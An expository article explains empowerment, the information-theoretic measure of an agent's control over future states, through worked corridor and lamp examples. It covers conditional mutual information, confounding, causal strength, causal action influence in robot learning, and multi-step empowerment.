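# Temporally extended controllability: measuring an agent's influence on future states with conditional mutual information

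## What does it mean to measure control over the future?

Temporally extended controllability is the degree to which an agent's present actions determine its situation some steps later. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot, a chess player or a computer program. Its control depends on how different the future would have been if it had acted differently. It has no control if all its actions lead to the same future, and as much control as its set of actions allows if each action leads to a different future. Most cases fall in between, because some actions have the same effect and chance makes the effects of others less predictable.

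Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, gives us a unit for these cases, the bit. If we treat the agent's action as a message and the later state as the received signal, the number of bits that get through measures the agent's control. The main version of this idea is called empowerment and comes from *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv.

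### A corridor of five cells

The *state* is everything about the situation that, together with the next action, fixes the probabilities of what follows. S_0 is the current state, A_0 is the action the agent takes there, and S_1 is the state one step later. Capital letters stand for uncertain quantities and small letters for their particular values. The *transition probabilities*, p(s_1 | s_0, a_0), give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. They describe the world and the agent's body. The agent's *policy* describes its behaviour separately, as a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.

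One example is a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent occupies one cell and has three actions: left, stay and right. Walls close both ends, and an agent that walks into a wall remains where it is. The state is the number of the agent's cell, and every transition probability is 0 or 1.

From cell 3, the agent can reach cell 2, 3 or 4 in one step. From cell 1, it can reach only cell 1 or 2, because moving left has the same result as staying put. The agent has three actions in both cells, so counting actions doesn't distinguish them, but counting reachable cells gives 3 and 2. Taking base-2 logarithms converts these counts to bits, so the agent has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of control in cell 3 and log₂ 2 = 1 bit in cell 1. Cells 2 and 4 also score 1.58 bits, since the agent can reach three cells from each.

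Because the measure is logarithmic, the control of independent agents adds. Two agents, each in the middle of a separate corridor, can bring about 3 × 3 = 9 joint outcomes. Together they have log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of control, twice the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits that each has alone.

Counting the states an agent can reach is enough only when each action has a single certain result. When an action has several possible results, two actions can lead to the same set of states with very different probabilities, so a general measure has to use the probabilities.

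### From uncertainty to control

The starting point is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ_x p(x) log (1/p(x))

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain bits with a guessing game. Suppose X is a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c or d with probability 1/8 each. A player who asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, and the entropy of X, written H(X), is also 1.75 bits. In general, the best strategy needs between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions on average. For a given number of possible values, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of that number.

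Entropy has a conditional form, H(Y | X), which is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average for someone who knows X. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity carries about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the agent's action, A_0, and Y is the next state, S_1. H(S_1) measures the uncertainty about the next state when the agent chooses its actions with given probabilities. H(S_1 | A_0) measures the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which is due to chance. The difference is the uncertainty that the actions account for. A leaf in a storm has a highly uncertain future but no influence on it, so both entropies are large and their difference is zero.

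A second way of writing the same number comes closer to the counterfactual question. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when P allows something that Q rules out. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

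I(A_0; S_1) = Σ_a p(a) D( p(s_1 | a) ‖ p(s_1) )

Each term compares the distribution of future states after one action with the average distribution over all the actions the agent might have taken. If the action makes no difference, the two distributions are the same and the term is zero.

Here, "different" means only that an observer could tell the outcomes apart, because mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the values, as Polyanskiy and Wu prove. Cells a metre long give the same 1.58 bits as cells a kilometre long. A switch that reliably turns on a lamp gives 1 bit, as does one that reliably floods a valley.

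Both formulas leave open where the agent started. *Conditional mutual information* puts the starting state in, by computing the mutual information separately for each one and averaging:

I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) = Σ_s p(s) I(A_0; S_1 | S_0 = s)

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits of information the action provides about the next state, given the current state. Conditioning on the current state separates the agent's influence from the effect of where it started. If the corridor agent is equally likely to start in any cell and uses its three actions equally often, the value is 1.32 bits.

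### Why the end cell scores 1 bit and not 0.92

That average of 1.32 depends on how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the agent is in cell 1 and chooses left, stay and right with probability 1/3 each. It ends in cell 1 with probability 2/3 and in cell 2 with probability 1/3. The action fully determines where the agent ends up, so the mutual information equals the entropy of this distribution, which is 0.92 bits. But a free choice between two futures ought to count as 1 bit.

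The missing 0.08 bits are an effect of the duplicate action. Because left and stay do the same thing, choosing evenly among actions means choosing unevenly among outcomes. An agent that goes right half the time, and divides the other half between left and stay in any way it likes, reaches the two cells equally often and gets the full bit. The divergences of the separate actions, in bits, show the same thing:

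| Action in cell 1 | Next cell | Divergence, each action 1/3 of the time | Divergence, right 1/2, left and stay 1/4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| stay | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 1.58 | 1 |
| weighted average | | 0.92 | 1 |

Under yet another policy the figure can drop to nothing. An agent that always goes right produces no variety at all, and its action carries 0 bits about the next state, although the second cell is as much within its choice as before. A measure of what the agent is able to do therefore cannot rest on whatever policy it happens to follow. *Channel capacity* removes the policy by taking the best case, the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing how often to use each input:

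C(s) = max_p(a) I(A_0; S_1 | S_0 = s)

This is one-step empowerment in state s. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) give the original definition in the same form in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, with a sequence of actions in place of A_0 and a later state in place of S_1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the distribution that attains the maximum is used to score the state and does not predict or recommend behaviour. The agent in cell 1 has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not it actually goes right half the time.

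*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows why capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable states when each action has only one possible outcome. H(S_1 | A_0) is then zero, so capacity is the maximum of H(S_1). Entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can always make them so by choosing actions with suitable probabilities. The logarithm of the number of reachable states gives the corridor values of 1.58 and 1.

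Counting reachable cells ignores how reliably the agent can choose between them. Suppose the floor of cell 1 is slippery, so that one time in ten the agent ends up in the other of the two cells from the one its action should lead to. The count is still 2, but whichever action the agent takes, someone who knows it is still uncertain about the result by 0.47 bits. The variety of outcomes is at most 1 bit, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the agent slips half the time, its action makes no difference and the capacity is zero, though both cells are still reachable. Polyanskiy and Wu do the same calculation for a noisy channel that flips some of the binary digits sent through it. Because this example is symmetric, we can find the maximum without a search, but in general it takes an iterative algorithm.

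The figure of 0.53 bits is a long-run rate. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity describes coding over many repeated uses of a channel, so an agent that faced this situation again and again could get messages through at a rate approaching 0.53 bits a step. This doesn't mean that a single step in the slippery cell gives the agent about half a choice. Capacity has a plain meaning for a single occasion only in a world without chance, where it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and an observer can tell apart.

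Mutual information is symmetric, so the action carries as many bits about the next state as the next state carries about the action, and we can't tell from mutual information alone which one is the cause. Capacity settles the direction by assuming that the agent can set its action freely. For that assumption to make sense, Salge and colleagues require the transition probabilities to describe interventions, meaning what would follow if the agent were made to take an action, regardless of what it was otherwise inclined to do. Probabilities estimated from a record of which actions and states occurred together may be different.

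### From counting moves to counting perceived effects

The idea is older than its information-theoretic form. In board games, a player's *mobility* is the number of moves open to them in a given position. Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), presented at a London symposium on information theory, proposed mobility as a guide for chess-playing machines. Slater described legal moves as degrees of freedom, which fall to zero for the loser at checkmate. In 380 tournament games in which neither side had won material by the 20th move, he found a close relation between the advantage in mobility at that move and the final result. Ranking games by mobility reduced misclassified results from 89 points per hundred, the figure for random guessing, to 63, an efficiency he thought rather low. His data also cannot show whether mobility helps win games or comes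 from already having the better position. He still speculated that the principle would hold for many other contests, "from draughts to war".

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues applied this idea to animals. Evolution provides feedback mainly through death, and that feedback is slow and sparse, so they conjectured that organisms might benefit from a general-purpose signal of how good a situation is, one that doesn't depend on a particular goal. They suggested sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as examples. They argued that each gives its owner more options, much as mobility does in the game of Othello.

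Counting moves doesn't work for organisms because, as in the corridor, different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. Capacity accounts for both, but it leaves open what makes two results different, a question that board games don't raise. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. Someone who looks only at the page sees the same result, while the reader feels and sees two different movements. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the firing, directly or indirectly, the patient cannot know about this control. They therefore count only the effects that reach the agent's own sensors. In a companion paper from the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, an agent with a hundred actions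 but only one perceived result has no control.

This choice matters even in the five-cell corridor. An agent's *observation* is what its sensors report, which may be less than the full state. Suppose the corridor agent can sense only whether it is at an end. From cell 3, all three actions lead to the same observation, "not at an end", so control falls from 1.58 bits to 0. From cell 1, the agent can still produce either observation, so it keeps its 1 bit. The middle of the corridor is now the worst place for control instead of the best, although the corridor and the agent's movements are unchanged. A coarser sensor can reverse the order of the cells in this way, but it can never increase the control measured from any of them.

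The companion paper begins with worlds where the sensors report the agent's exact position, so observation and state coincide. On an open grid where the agent can stay still or step in any of four directions, every cell has a one-step value of log 5 = 2.32 bits. In a ten-by-ten maze, the one-step values range from 2.32 bits, where no wall is in the way, down to 1 bit in the dead ends, where the agent can only stay or go back. Three of the five actions are useless in a dead end, compared with one at the end of the corridor.

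In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) later explicitly described the measure as a generalised mobility. To picture it, they suggested removing the agent's controller, the part that makes decisions, and studying what the "empty shell" of its body could do in its surroundings and detect through its senses.

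## Why must the current state be held fixed?

An agent's situation usually affects both what it does and what happens next. A record of only its actions and later states therefore mixes the effects of the actions with what the situation would have produced anyway. The corridor calculations avoided this by treating each starting cell separately. The example of a lamp that is either lit or dark shows that ignoring the starting state can make the agent's measured influence too high or too low.

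### A dead button and a working one

Let S_0 be 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark, each with probability 1/2. Let A_0 be 1 if the agent presses a button and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose first that no wire runs from the button. The lamp keeps its value, so S_1 = S_0, and the agent happens to press whenever the lamp is lit, so A_0 = S_0. Anyone who hears the presses can predict the later lamp without error:

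I(A_0; S_1) = H(S_1) − H(S_1 | A_0) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

This is a full bit of apparent influence from a button that does nothing. It disappears once we fix the current state. A lamp that is lit now is certain to be lit next, which leaves no uncertainty for the action to remove:

I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) = H(S_1 | S_0) − H(S_1 | S_0, A_0) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

Once the wire is connected, each press switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on, so S_1 = S_0 XOR A_0, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. The agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press. Someone who hears a press but never saw the lamp learns nothing about whether it is now lit, because the press lit the lamp if it was dark and put it out if it was lit. The mutual information I(A_0; S_1) is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the agent decides every time what the lamp will do. With the current state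 held fixed, the lamp's next state is uncertain before the agent's choice is known and certain afterwards, so I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Both results follow from the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us count what the action tells about S_0 and S_1 together in either order. Rearranged, it gives the exact effect of holding the state fixed:

I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) − I(A_0; S_1) = I(A_0; S_0 | S_1) − I(A_0; S_0)

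The last term, I(A_0; S_0), is the information that the action carries about the current state, which conditioning removes. It is 1 bit for the dead button. The term before it is positive when the action and starting state together explain a result that neither explains alone. It is 1 bit for the working button, because someone who knows whether the button was pressed and sees the lamp afterwards can work out the lamp's earlier state. If the agent chooses its actions independently of the state, I(A_0; S_0) is zero, so holding the state fixed cannot lower the figure.

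Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that training an agent to maximise the measure without conditioning on the current state can lead to degenerate behaviour. If an agent always turns left in one room and right in another, its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in. Within each room, they carry almost no information about what follows, because the action never varies.

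### One state or an average over states

I(A_0; S_1 | S_0 = s) is the value for a single state s, while I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) averages these values over starting states and so depends on how often the agent starts in each one. The corridor average of 1.32 bits is for an agent equally likely to start in any cell. If the agent started only at the ends, the same behaviour would average 0.92 bits.

An average also doesn't show where an agent has control. An agent with 1 bit of control in one state out of a hundred and none in the others has the same average, 0.01 bits, as an agent with 0.01 bits in every state. We need the value for each state to decide which state is better to be in, or when a robot can affect an object. The average is useful for comparing bodies or sensors across the situations an agent will meet.

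### Contextual empowerment

Channel capacity needs the same care, because the best way of choosing actions differs from state to state. Klyubin and colleagues dealt with this in their 2008 paper by defining *contextual empowerment*. A context C is any collection of variables that the actions in question cannot affect. For each value c of the context we find the capacity, and then we average:

C(A_0 → S_1 | C) = Σ_c p(c) max_p(a) I(A_0; S_1 | C = c)

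When all five starting cells are equally likely, the corridor agent's capacity averages 1.35 bits with the full state as context, but is only 0.4 bits without any context. The agent reaches this 0.4-bit maximum by going left half the time and right half the time. It then finishes in cell 1 or cell 5 with total probability 0.4, and an observer can infer its direction only from those two cells.

Knowing the context can never lower the average capacity. To prove this, take the action probabilities p*(a) that attain the capacity without context, and use them in every context. The action is then independent of C, so I(A_0; C) = 0, and the chain rule gives

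I(A_0; S_1 | C) = I(A_0; S_1, C) ≥ I(A_0; S_1)

The inequality holds because the later state and the context together provide at least as much information about the action as the later state alone. The right-hand side is the capacity without context. The left-hand side is an average over contexts, and replacing p*(a) in each context with the best distribution for that context cannot decrease it. The idea behind the proof, as Klyubin and colleagues put it, is that an agent that ignores its context is a special case of one that has it.

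The guarantee applies to the average over contexts, not to each one. Suppose a button lights a dark lamp if its wire is intact, and the wire is broken half the time. An agent that can't tell whether the wire is intact has a capacity of 0.32 bits. An agent that can tell has 1 bit when the wire is intact and 0 when it is broken, because it then knows it has no control. Its average is 0.5 bits. The guarantee also requires that actions cannot affect the context. If the context included the later state, the action would add no information about that state, and every agent would score zero.

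Klyubin and colleagues distinguish an "objective" context from a "subjective" one. The objective context is the full state of the world, which an outside observer or the programmer of a simulation may know. A subjective context contains only the agent's own sensor readings and past actions, which are the most it can know about its situation. If the switching lamp's sensor works only intermittently, an agent with a memory can work out whether the lamp is lit from the last reading and the presses since, so it keeps its full bit of control. An agent that has only a blank current reading has zero bits. If the sensors always report the full state, the two kinds of context give the same value.

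Complete histories soon become too numerous to handle, so Klyubin and colleagues propose a *context automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states that updates its state after each action and sensor reading. They search for the automaton whose states raise contextual empowerment furthest above empowerment without context. The agent can estimate both values from its own experience alone, so it can judge what is worth remembering.

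### When the number is causal

Fixing the state worked for the dead button because the lamp's current state accounted for all the dependence between the press and the lamp's later state. This can fail if the records leave out part of the state. Suppose the lamp is always dark at the start, and half the time a hidden timer goes off, which both lights the lamp and prompts the agent to press the dead button. The records contain only the lamp and the presses. Because S_0 never varies in them, conditioning on it changes nothing, and I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) is 1 bit even though the agent has no control over the lamp.

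The press and the light share a hidden common cause, or *confounder*. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive one have worse outcomes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation for the difference between observing an action and setting it. He writes p(s_1 | a_0) for the chance of a result among the cases where someone observed the action, and p(s_1 | do(a_0)) for its chance if someone stepped in and set the action. Control concerns the second probability, which may be impossible to calculate from any number of records when there is a hidden common cause.

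Randomising the action or observing the full state prevents this error. If a coin decides when the agent presses, the timer no longer influences the press, and the spurious bit disappears. If the full state is observed, including the timer, p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) and p(s_1 | s_0, do(a_0)) are equal wherever the records contain the action, because s_0 then includes every common cause of the action and the next state. Klyubin and colleagues mention that this works in simulations, where the experimenter can observe the whole system at successive steps.

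Even with full observation, conditional mutual information can miss an agent's influence if the agent always acts the same way in a given state. For example, an agent that wants darkness might press the working button exactly when the lamp is lit, so that the lamp is always dark afterwards. Given the current state, neither the action nor the result varies, so the conditional mutual information is 0 bits. The records would give the same value if the agent had no control, even though a lit lamp would have stayed lit without the press.

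The remedy is to use a policy that gives every action some chance in every state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the full state is observed, if the result doesn't depend on the action under such a policy, it can't depend on the action under any other. Dependence requires at least two actions that lead to different probabilities of what follows, and a policy that gives every action some chance will use both. One such policy is therefore enough to determine whether an agent has control in a state. The amount in bits still changes with the policy, as it did in the end cell of the corridor.

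### Transfer entropy, information flow and causal strength

Several older and newer measures of influence differ from I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) in what they hold fixed and in whether they use observed or set values. *Transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, measures how much one time series tells about the next value of another. It is also a conditional mutual information, but it holds fixed only the past of the affected series:

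T(X → Y) = I(past of X; Y_t | past of Y)

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) describe a simple case where transfer entropy fails to detect influence. Two units hold opposite values, 0 and 1, and at every step each copies the other. Both series alternate, so each unit's past already predicts its next value and the transfer entropy is zero, even though each new value came from the other unit. The records would be identical if each unit instead inverted its own value at every step, with no contact between them, so no formula applied to the records alone can tell the two systems apart. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) raise the same objection to directed information, a related measure that also conditions on the past of the affected series.

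Ay and Polani replace observed probabilities by those that hold under intervention. They compare the idea to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. For an action and a later state, with the current state set from outside, their *information flow* is

I(A_0 → S_1 | do(S_0)) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a p(a | do(s)) D( p(s_1 | do(a, s)) ‖ Σ_a' p(a' | do(s)) p(s_1 | do(a', s)) )

This flow has the same form as conditional mutual information, but with every state and action set by intervention. It is 1 bit for the units that copy each other and 0 for those that invert themselves. However, the action frequencies, p(a | do(s)), still come from the agent's own habits. For the agent that always turns the lamp off, setting the lamp's state also determines the action, so the flow is again zero.

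Janzing and colleagues object to information flow on exactly these grounds, with an XOR example of the same form. In their own measure, *causal strength*, they treat the link from action to result as a wire and ask how much would change if someone cut it. The person who cuts the wire feeds the loose end with random actions, which occur as often as before but no longer depend on the state. Causal strength is the divergence between the original behaviour of the system and its behaviour after the cut:

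Σ_s,a p(s, a) D( p(s_1 | s, a) ‖ Σ_a' p(a') p(s_1 | s, a') )

The paper's example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the link means giving out the same number of doses at random. For the agent that keeps the lamp dark, random presses would leave the lamp lit half the time, so the causal strength is 1 bit.

They also prove that causal strength equals the conditional mutual information plus a term that is never negative. If the full state is observed, I(A_0; S_1 | S_0) can therefore understate the strength of the link but cannot overstate it. The extra term is zero when the agent chooses its actions independently of the state. The table below gives the values for the four lamps in bits. For the timer, the last three columns use the true mechanism, including its hidden part.

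| Situation | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Information flow | Causal strength | Average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead button, pressed when lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working button, pressed at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working button, pressed when lit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead button, hidden timer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal strength and capacity are equal here only because the agent presses half the time. If it pressed at random one time in ten, causal strength would fall to 0.47 bits and capacity would stay at 1. Janzing and colleagues considered capacity but decided against it because it gives weight to actions that seldom or never occur, and sparse data provide little information about those actions. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to explain how a system behaves as it runs. Empowerment concerns what the agent could do,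 so it must also count the rare actions.

### Causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues used the state-specific quantity to help robots learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent improves by trial and error from rewards. A robot arm can move an object only by touching it, and an untrained arm rarely touches anything, so most of its experience has little to do with the task. A signal for when the arm's actions can affect the object would help to pick out the relevant moments.

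Their measure, *causal action influence*, concerns one object or other entity j at a time:

C^j(s) = I(A_0; S_1^j | S_0 = s)

Here S_1^j is the next state of that entity, and all possible actions are equally likely, whatever the robot's policy. This makes the action independent of the state, so the average of C^j(s) equals the causal strength of Janzing and colleagues. C^j(s) can't exceed the state's one-step empowerment, and computing it doesn't require a search for the best action probabilities. It describes the situation rather than the action taken. An arm that is close to an object and moves away still counts as having influence, because another movement would have touched the object.

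Nobody can list the transition probabilities for a real or simulated robot, so Seitzer and colleagues estimate them. Their neural network takes the state and an action and predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve for the object's next position. To score a state, they draw 64 random actions, predict the outcome of each, and average each prediction's divergence from the mixture of all 64. If the object is out of reach, the predictions coincide and the score is close to zero.

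Causal action influence was tested on whether it picks out the states where the agent can influence an object. One test used a one-dimensional world where the agent knocks an object towards a goal, and the other used a simulated arm that picks up and places a block. The measure was average precision, which reaches 1 when every state with influence ranks above every state without it. Causal action influence scored 0.98 in the first world and 0.96 in the second. The entropy of the object's next position, which also reflects movement that the agent didn't cause, scored 0.47 and 0.73. A signal for physical contact scored 0.78 and 0.77, and a method based on the internal weights of a Transformer network scored 0.13 and 0.44. For the arm, the states with influence were identified using an estimate of how far it could move in one step, so the accuracy of the arm's scores depends on that estimate.

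Seitzer and colleagues then used the measure in three ways, on simulated arms that received a reward only when they reached the goal:

- As a bonus added to the reward. On the pick-and-place task, the arm reached a 60% success rate about four times faster than with the same learning algorithm and no bonus. With the bonus as its only reward, it learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air.
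- As a guide to exploration. In place of a purely random exploratory action, the arm took the one whose predicted outcome differed most from the average. This roughly halved the experience it needed.
- As a way of choosing which stored episodes to learn from again. Replaying episodes with more influence more often made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster, again measured at 60% success, than a standard scheme that favours surprising experiences. It matched or beat a scheme that had access to the physics of the simulation.

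With all three together, the pick-and-place arm reached 95% success within 3,000 episodes. Seitzer and colleagues also tried the replay method on a rotating table, where measuring only movement would be misleading because the object moves whether or not the arm does anything.

To treat the score as a measure of causal influence, the method assumes that the robot observes the full state, that someone has already divided the state into separate objects, and that the learned model is accurate. Seitzer and colleagues report that the networks sometimes had difficulty learning the link between actions and objects. The score measures influence only one step ahead and misses influence that passes through another object.

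### Later uses

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) used the measure for the opposite purpose, to find what a robot does not affect. Its robots learn only from fixed recordings. If the recordings show a cabinet being opened only when the microwave is already open, the robot may fail when the microwave is closed. The method scores the robot's influence on every object at every recorded step. When an object's score falls below a threshold, the method replaces that object's movement with one from another recording, which creates combinations that nobody demonstrated.

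They tested this in a simulated kitchen where objects the robot didn't need often started in unfamiliar positions. The robot moved the kettle successfully in 81% of attempts, compared with 18% for the best alternative, and opened the microwave in 75%, compared with 7%. The other tasks gained much less. Success was 13% on a burner and 14% on a sliding cabinet, where the best alternative reached 10%. It was 1% on a light switch and zero on a hinged cabinet. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the recordings lacked the arm movements needed to begin some of these tasks, which rearranging objects cannot add.

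In a separate task that involved pushing two blocks, the method made little difference with all 20,000 recordings but helped when only a fifth of them were available. The method relies on objects rarely affecting one another. In a stack of blocks, for example, swapping the bottom block for one elsewhere would leave the others unsupported.

Belikov's 2026 paper also uses the one-step information at a given state, but as a reward computed from the agent's own policy instead of uniform random actions. The result is still a lower bound on empowerment. However, the agent can raise a state's score by varying its actions more, whereas with uniform random actions the score changes only if the world or the model of it changes.

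## How is the measure extended from one action to a sequence?

Much of an agent's control takes more than one step. A robot arm that is ten movements away from a block cannot affect where the block will be after the next movement, although it could pick the block up within a few seconds. One-step empowerment gives the arm no credit for this. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined the measure in 2005 for a sequence of n actions and the state n steps later. With the starting state held fixed, the definition is

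E_n(s) = max_p(a_0, …, a_{n−1}) I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_n | S_0 = s)

The measure for a sequence of n actions is called *n-step empowerment*, and n is its *horizon*. The definition is *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence before the first step and carries it out without observing the results along the way. An agent that can react to what it observes may have more control, but that control is harder to calculate.

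### A sequence as a single input

The formula treats a sequence as one choice. The corridor agent has three actions and therefore nine two-step sequences, so for this calculation it might as well have nine buttons and press one of them once. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives this as the reason for the open-loop restriction: the 2014 paper can treat each sequence as an atomic action without any inner structure, which greatly simplifies both the theory and the computation. The calculation needs only the probability of each final state after each sequence. We get it by multiplying the one-step transition probabilities and summing over the states in between:

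p(s_n | s_0, a_0, …, a_{n−1}) = Σ_{s_1, …, s_{n−1}} p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) p(s_2 | s_1, a_1) … p(s_n | s_{n−1}, a_{n−1})

The maximum is over joint probabilities, so the actions in a sequence can depend on one another, which matters even in the corridor. From cell 3, one of the nine two-step sequences ends in cell 1, two end in cell 2, three in cell 3, two in cell 4 and one in cell 5. An agent that uses all nine equally often ends in cell 3 more often than in any other cell, and gets 2.20 bits. If it picks one sequence for each cell and uses those five equally often, it gets log 5 = 2.32 bits.

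An agent that chose its two actions independently could not reach 2.32 bits. To finish in each end cell with probability 1/5, it would have to go left then right, or right then left, with a total probability of at least 2/5. Both sequences end in cell 3, which should be reached with probability only 1/5. The best plan therefore links the two actions. For example, an agent that starts by going right may always go right again. The second action still depends only on the agent's own plan and not on anything it observes, so this isn't feedback.

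### Why the value is the logarithm of the number of reachable states

Suppose chance plays no part, so each sequence leads from s to one certain state. Let R_n(s) be the set of states that at least one n-step sequence reaches, and |R_n(s)| the number of states in it. Then

E_n(s) = log |R_n(s)|

The proof is the same as for one step, with action sequences in place of single actions. The sequence determines the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of S_n, which is at most log |R_n(s)|.

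The agent attains this limit by picking one sequence for each reachable state and using only those, each with probability 1/|R_n(s)|. The proof doesn't depend on how many sequences lead to each state, so extra sequences to the same state don't increase the measure.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves the same result, which applies only if the starting information settles everything that could affect the outcome, including future chance events. In the cell with the slippery floor, for example, an agent that knew in advance whether it would slip could choose the opposite action when it was about to slip. It would then always end up where it wanted and have a full bit of control. Given only the current state, it has 0.53 bits, as before.

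### Why one-step values don't add up

Adding the control at each step can overstate the control over two steps. In the corridor, an agent in cell 3 has log 3 = 1.58 bits, and it again has 1.58 bits wherever it goes next (cell 2, 3 or 4). The sum is 3.17 bits, the logarithm of nine, but the agent can reach only five cells in two steps, so the true value is log 5 = 2.32 bits. Going left and then staying leads to the same cell as staying and then going left, but the sum counts these as different results.

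Adding up the one-step values can also give too low a total. Belikov describes a world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the agent sees 0 at the start and 0 again after its first action. After its second action, it sees the XOR of the two, which shows whether the actions matched but not what either one was. Suppose the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. The first action has no visible effect, so its one-step value is zero. The second action's value is also zero given only the earlier display, because the unknown first action makes both results equally likely whichever second action the agent chooses. But the two actions together determine the last display, so the two-step value is 1 bit.

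This example requires observations that hide part of the state. The display is 0 after either first action, so the world must store that action in a hidden part of the state. The full state would include it by definition, so the first action would have 1 bit of influence on the next full state, and the second would have another bit given that state. The sum would be 2 bits, which is too high if the final state contains only the XOR.

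In fact, if S_t is always the full state, the sum can never be too low:

I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_n | S_0 = s) ≤ Σ_t I(A_t; S_{t+1} | S_t)

Both sides use the same action probabilities, and the sum averages over the states that the agent meets on the way from s. To see why this holds, imagine an observer who sees every state along the way. This observer knows at least as much about the actions as one who sees only the last state. By the chain rule, what the observer learns is a sum with one term for each step:

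H(S_{t+1} | S_0, …, S_t) − H(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

If the observer forgets all the earlier states except S_t, the first entropy cannot fall, and the term becomes I(A_t; S_{t+1} | S_t). The subtracted entropy is conditioned only on S_t and A_t because S_t is the full state, and together with A_t it determines the probabilities of S_{t+1}.

Programs that plan for rewards often use *value iteration*, which works out how good a state is from its immediate reward and the values of the neighbouring states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contrasts this with n-step empowerment, which its program computes by listing all the action sequences for each state and solving a separate maximisation, without using any results from the neighbours. In the corridor, the neighbours' values aren't enough to work out two-step empowerment. The agent can reach three cells in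 one step from each of cells 2, 3 and 4. Judging from those numbers alone, it might reach anywhere from three to nine cells in two steps from cell 3, depending on how much the three sets overlap.

### The final state, the whole trajectory or a random moment

The definition looks at the result only once, after the last action. Klyubin and colleagues made this choice for simplicity, since the effects of a sequence could be "smeared" over many moments. They also allowed other choices, including the whole series of readings from S_1 to S_n, which makes the measure *trajectory empowerment*:

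max_p(a_0, …, a_{n−1}) I(A_0, …, A_{n−1}; S_1, …, S_n | S_0 = s)

The value for the whole trajectory is never smaller than the value for the final state, because the trajectory includes the final state. From cell 3, the nine two-step sequences produce nine different trajectories, so the corridor agent has log 9 = 3.17 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for the final state alone. This equals the sum of the one-step values, because an observer can identify each action from the trajectory.

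Whether to measure control over the final state or over the whole sequence of states depends on whether the intermediate states matter. With the working lamp button, an agent can leave the lamp lit or dark however many steps it has, so its control over the final state is always 1 bit. This is the relevant measure for someone who only wants a dark room at bedtime. Over ten steps, the agent can also produce 2¹⁰ different patterns of light and darkness, so its control over the whole sequence is 10 bits, which is the relevant measure for sending a message in Morse code.

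Ranking states by trajectories has the drawback that pointless detours raise a state's score. On an open grid with four moves and the option of staying put, each of the 5ⁿ sequences of n actions produces a different trajectory, even if most of them end in the same few places. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the agent can sense every action it has taken. It can then tell all its sequences apart in every state, so every state scores the same. They suggest that sensor readings taken before the agent has finished acting partly measure the richness of its action history.

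Researchers must also choose which part of the final state to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the state as a list of numbers and uses a matrix, called a sensor, to select the components that the agent seeks to control. For example, the sensor might select a robot's position but not its speed.

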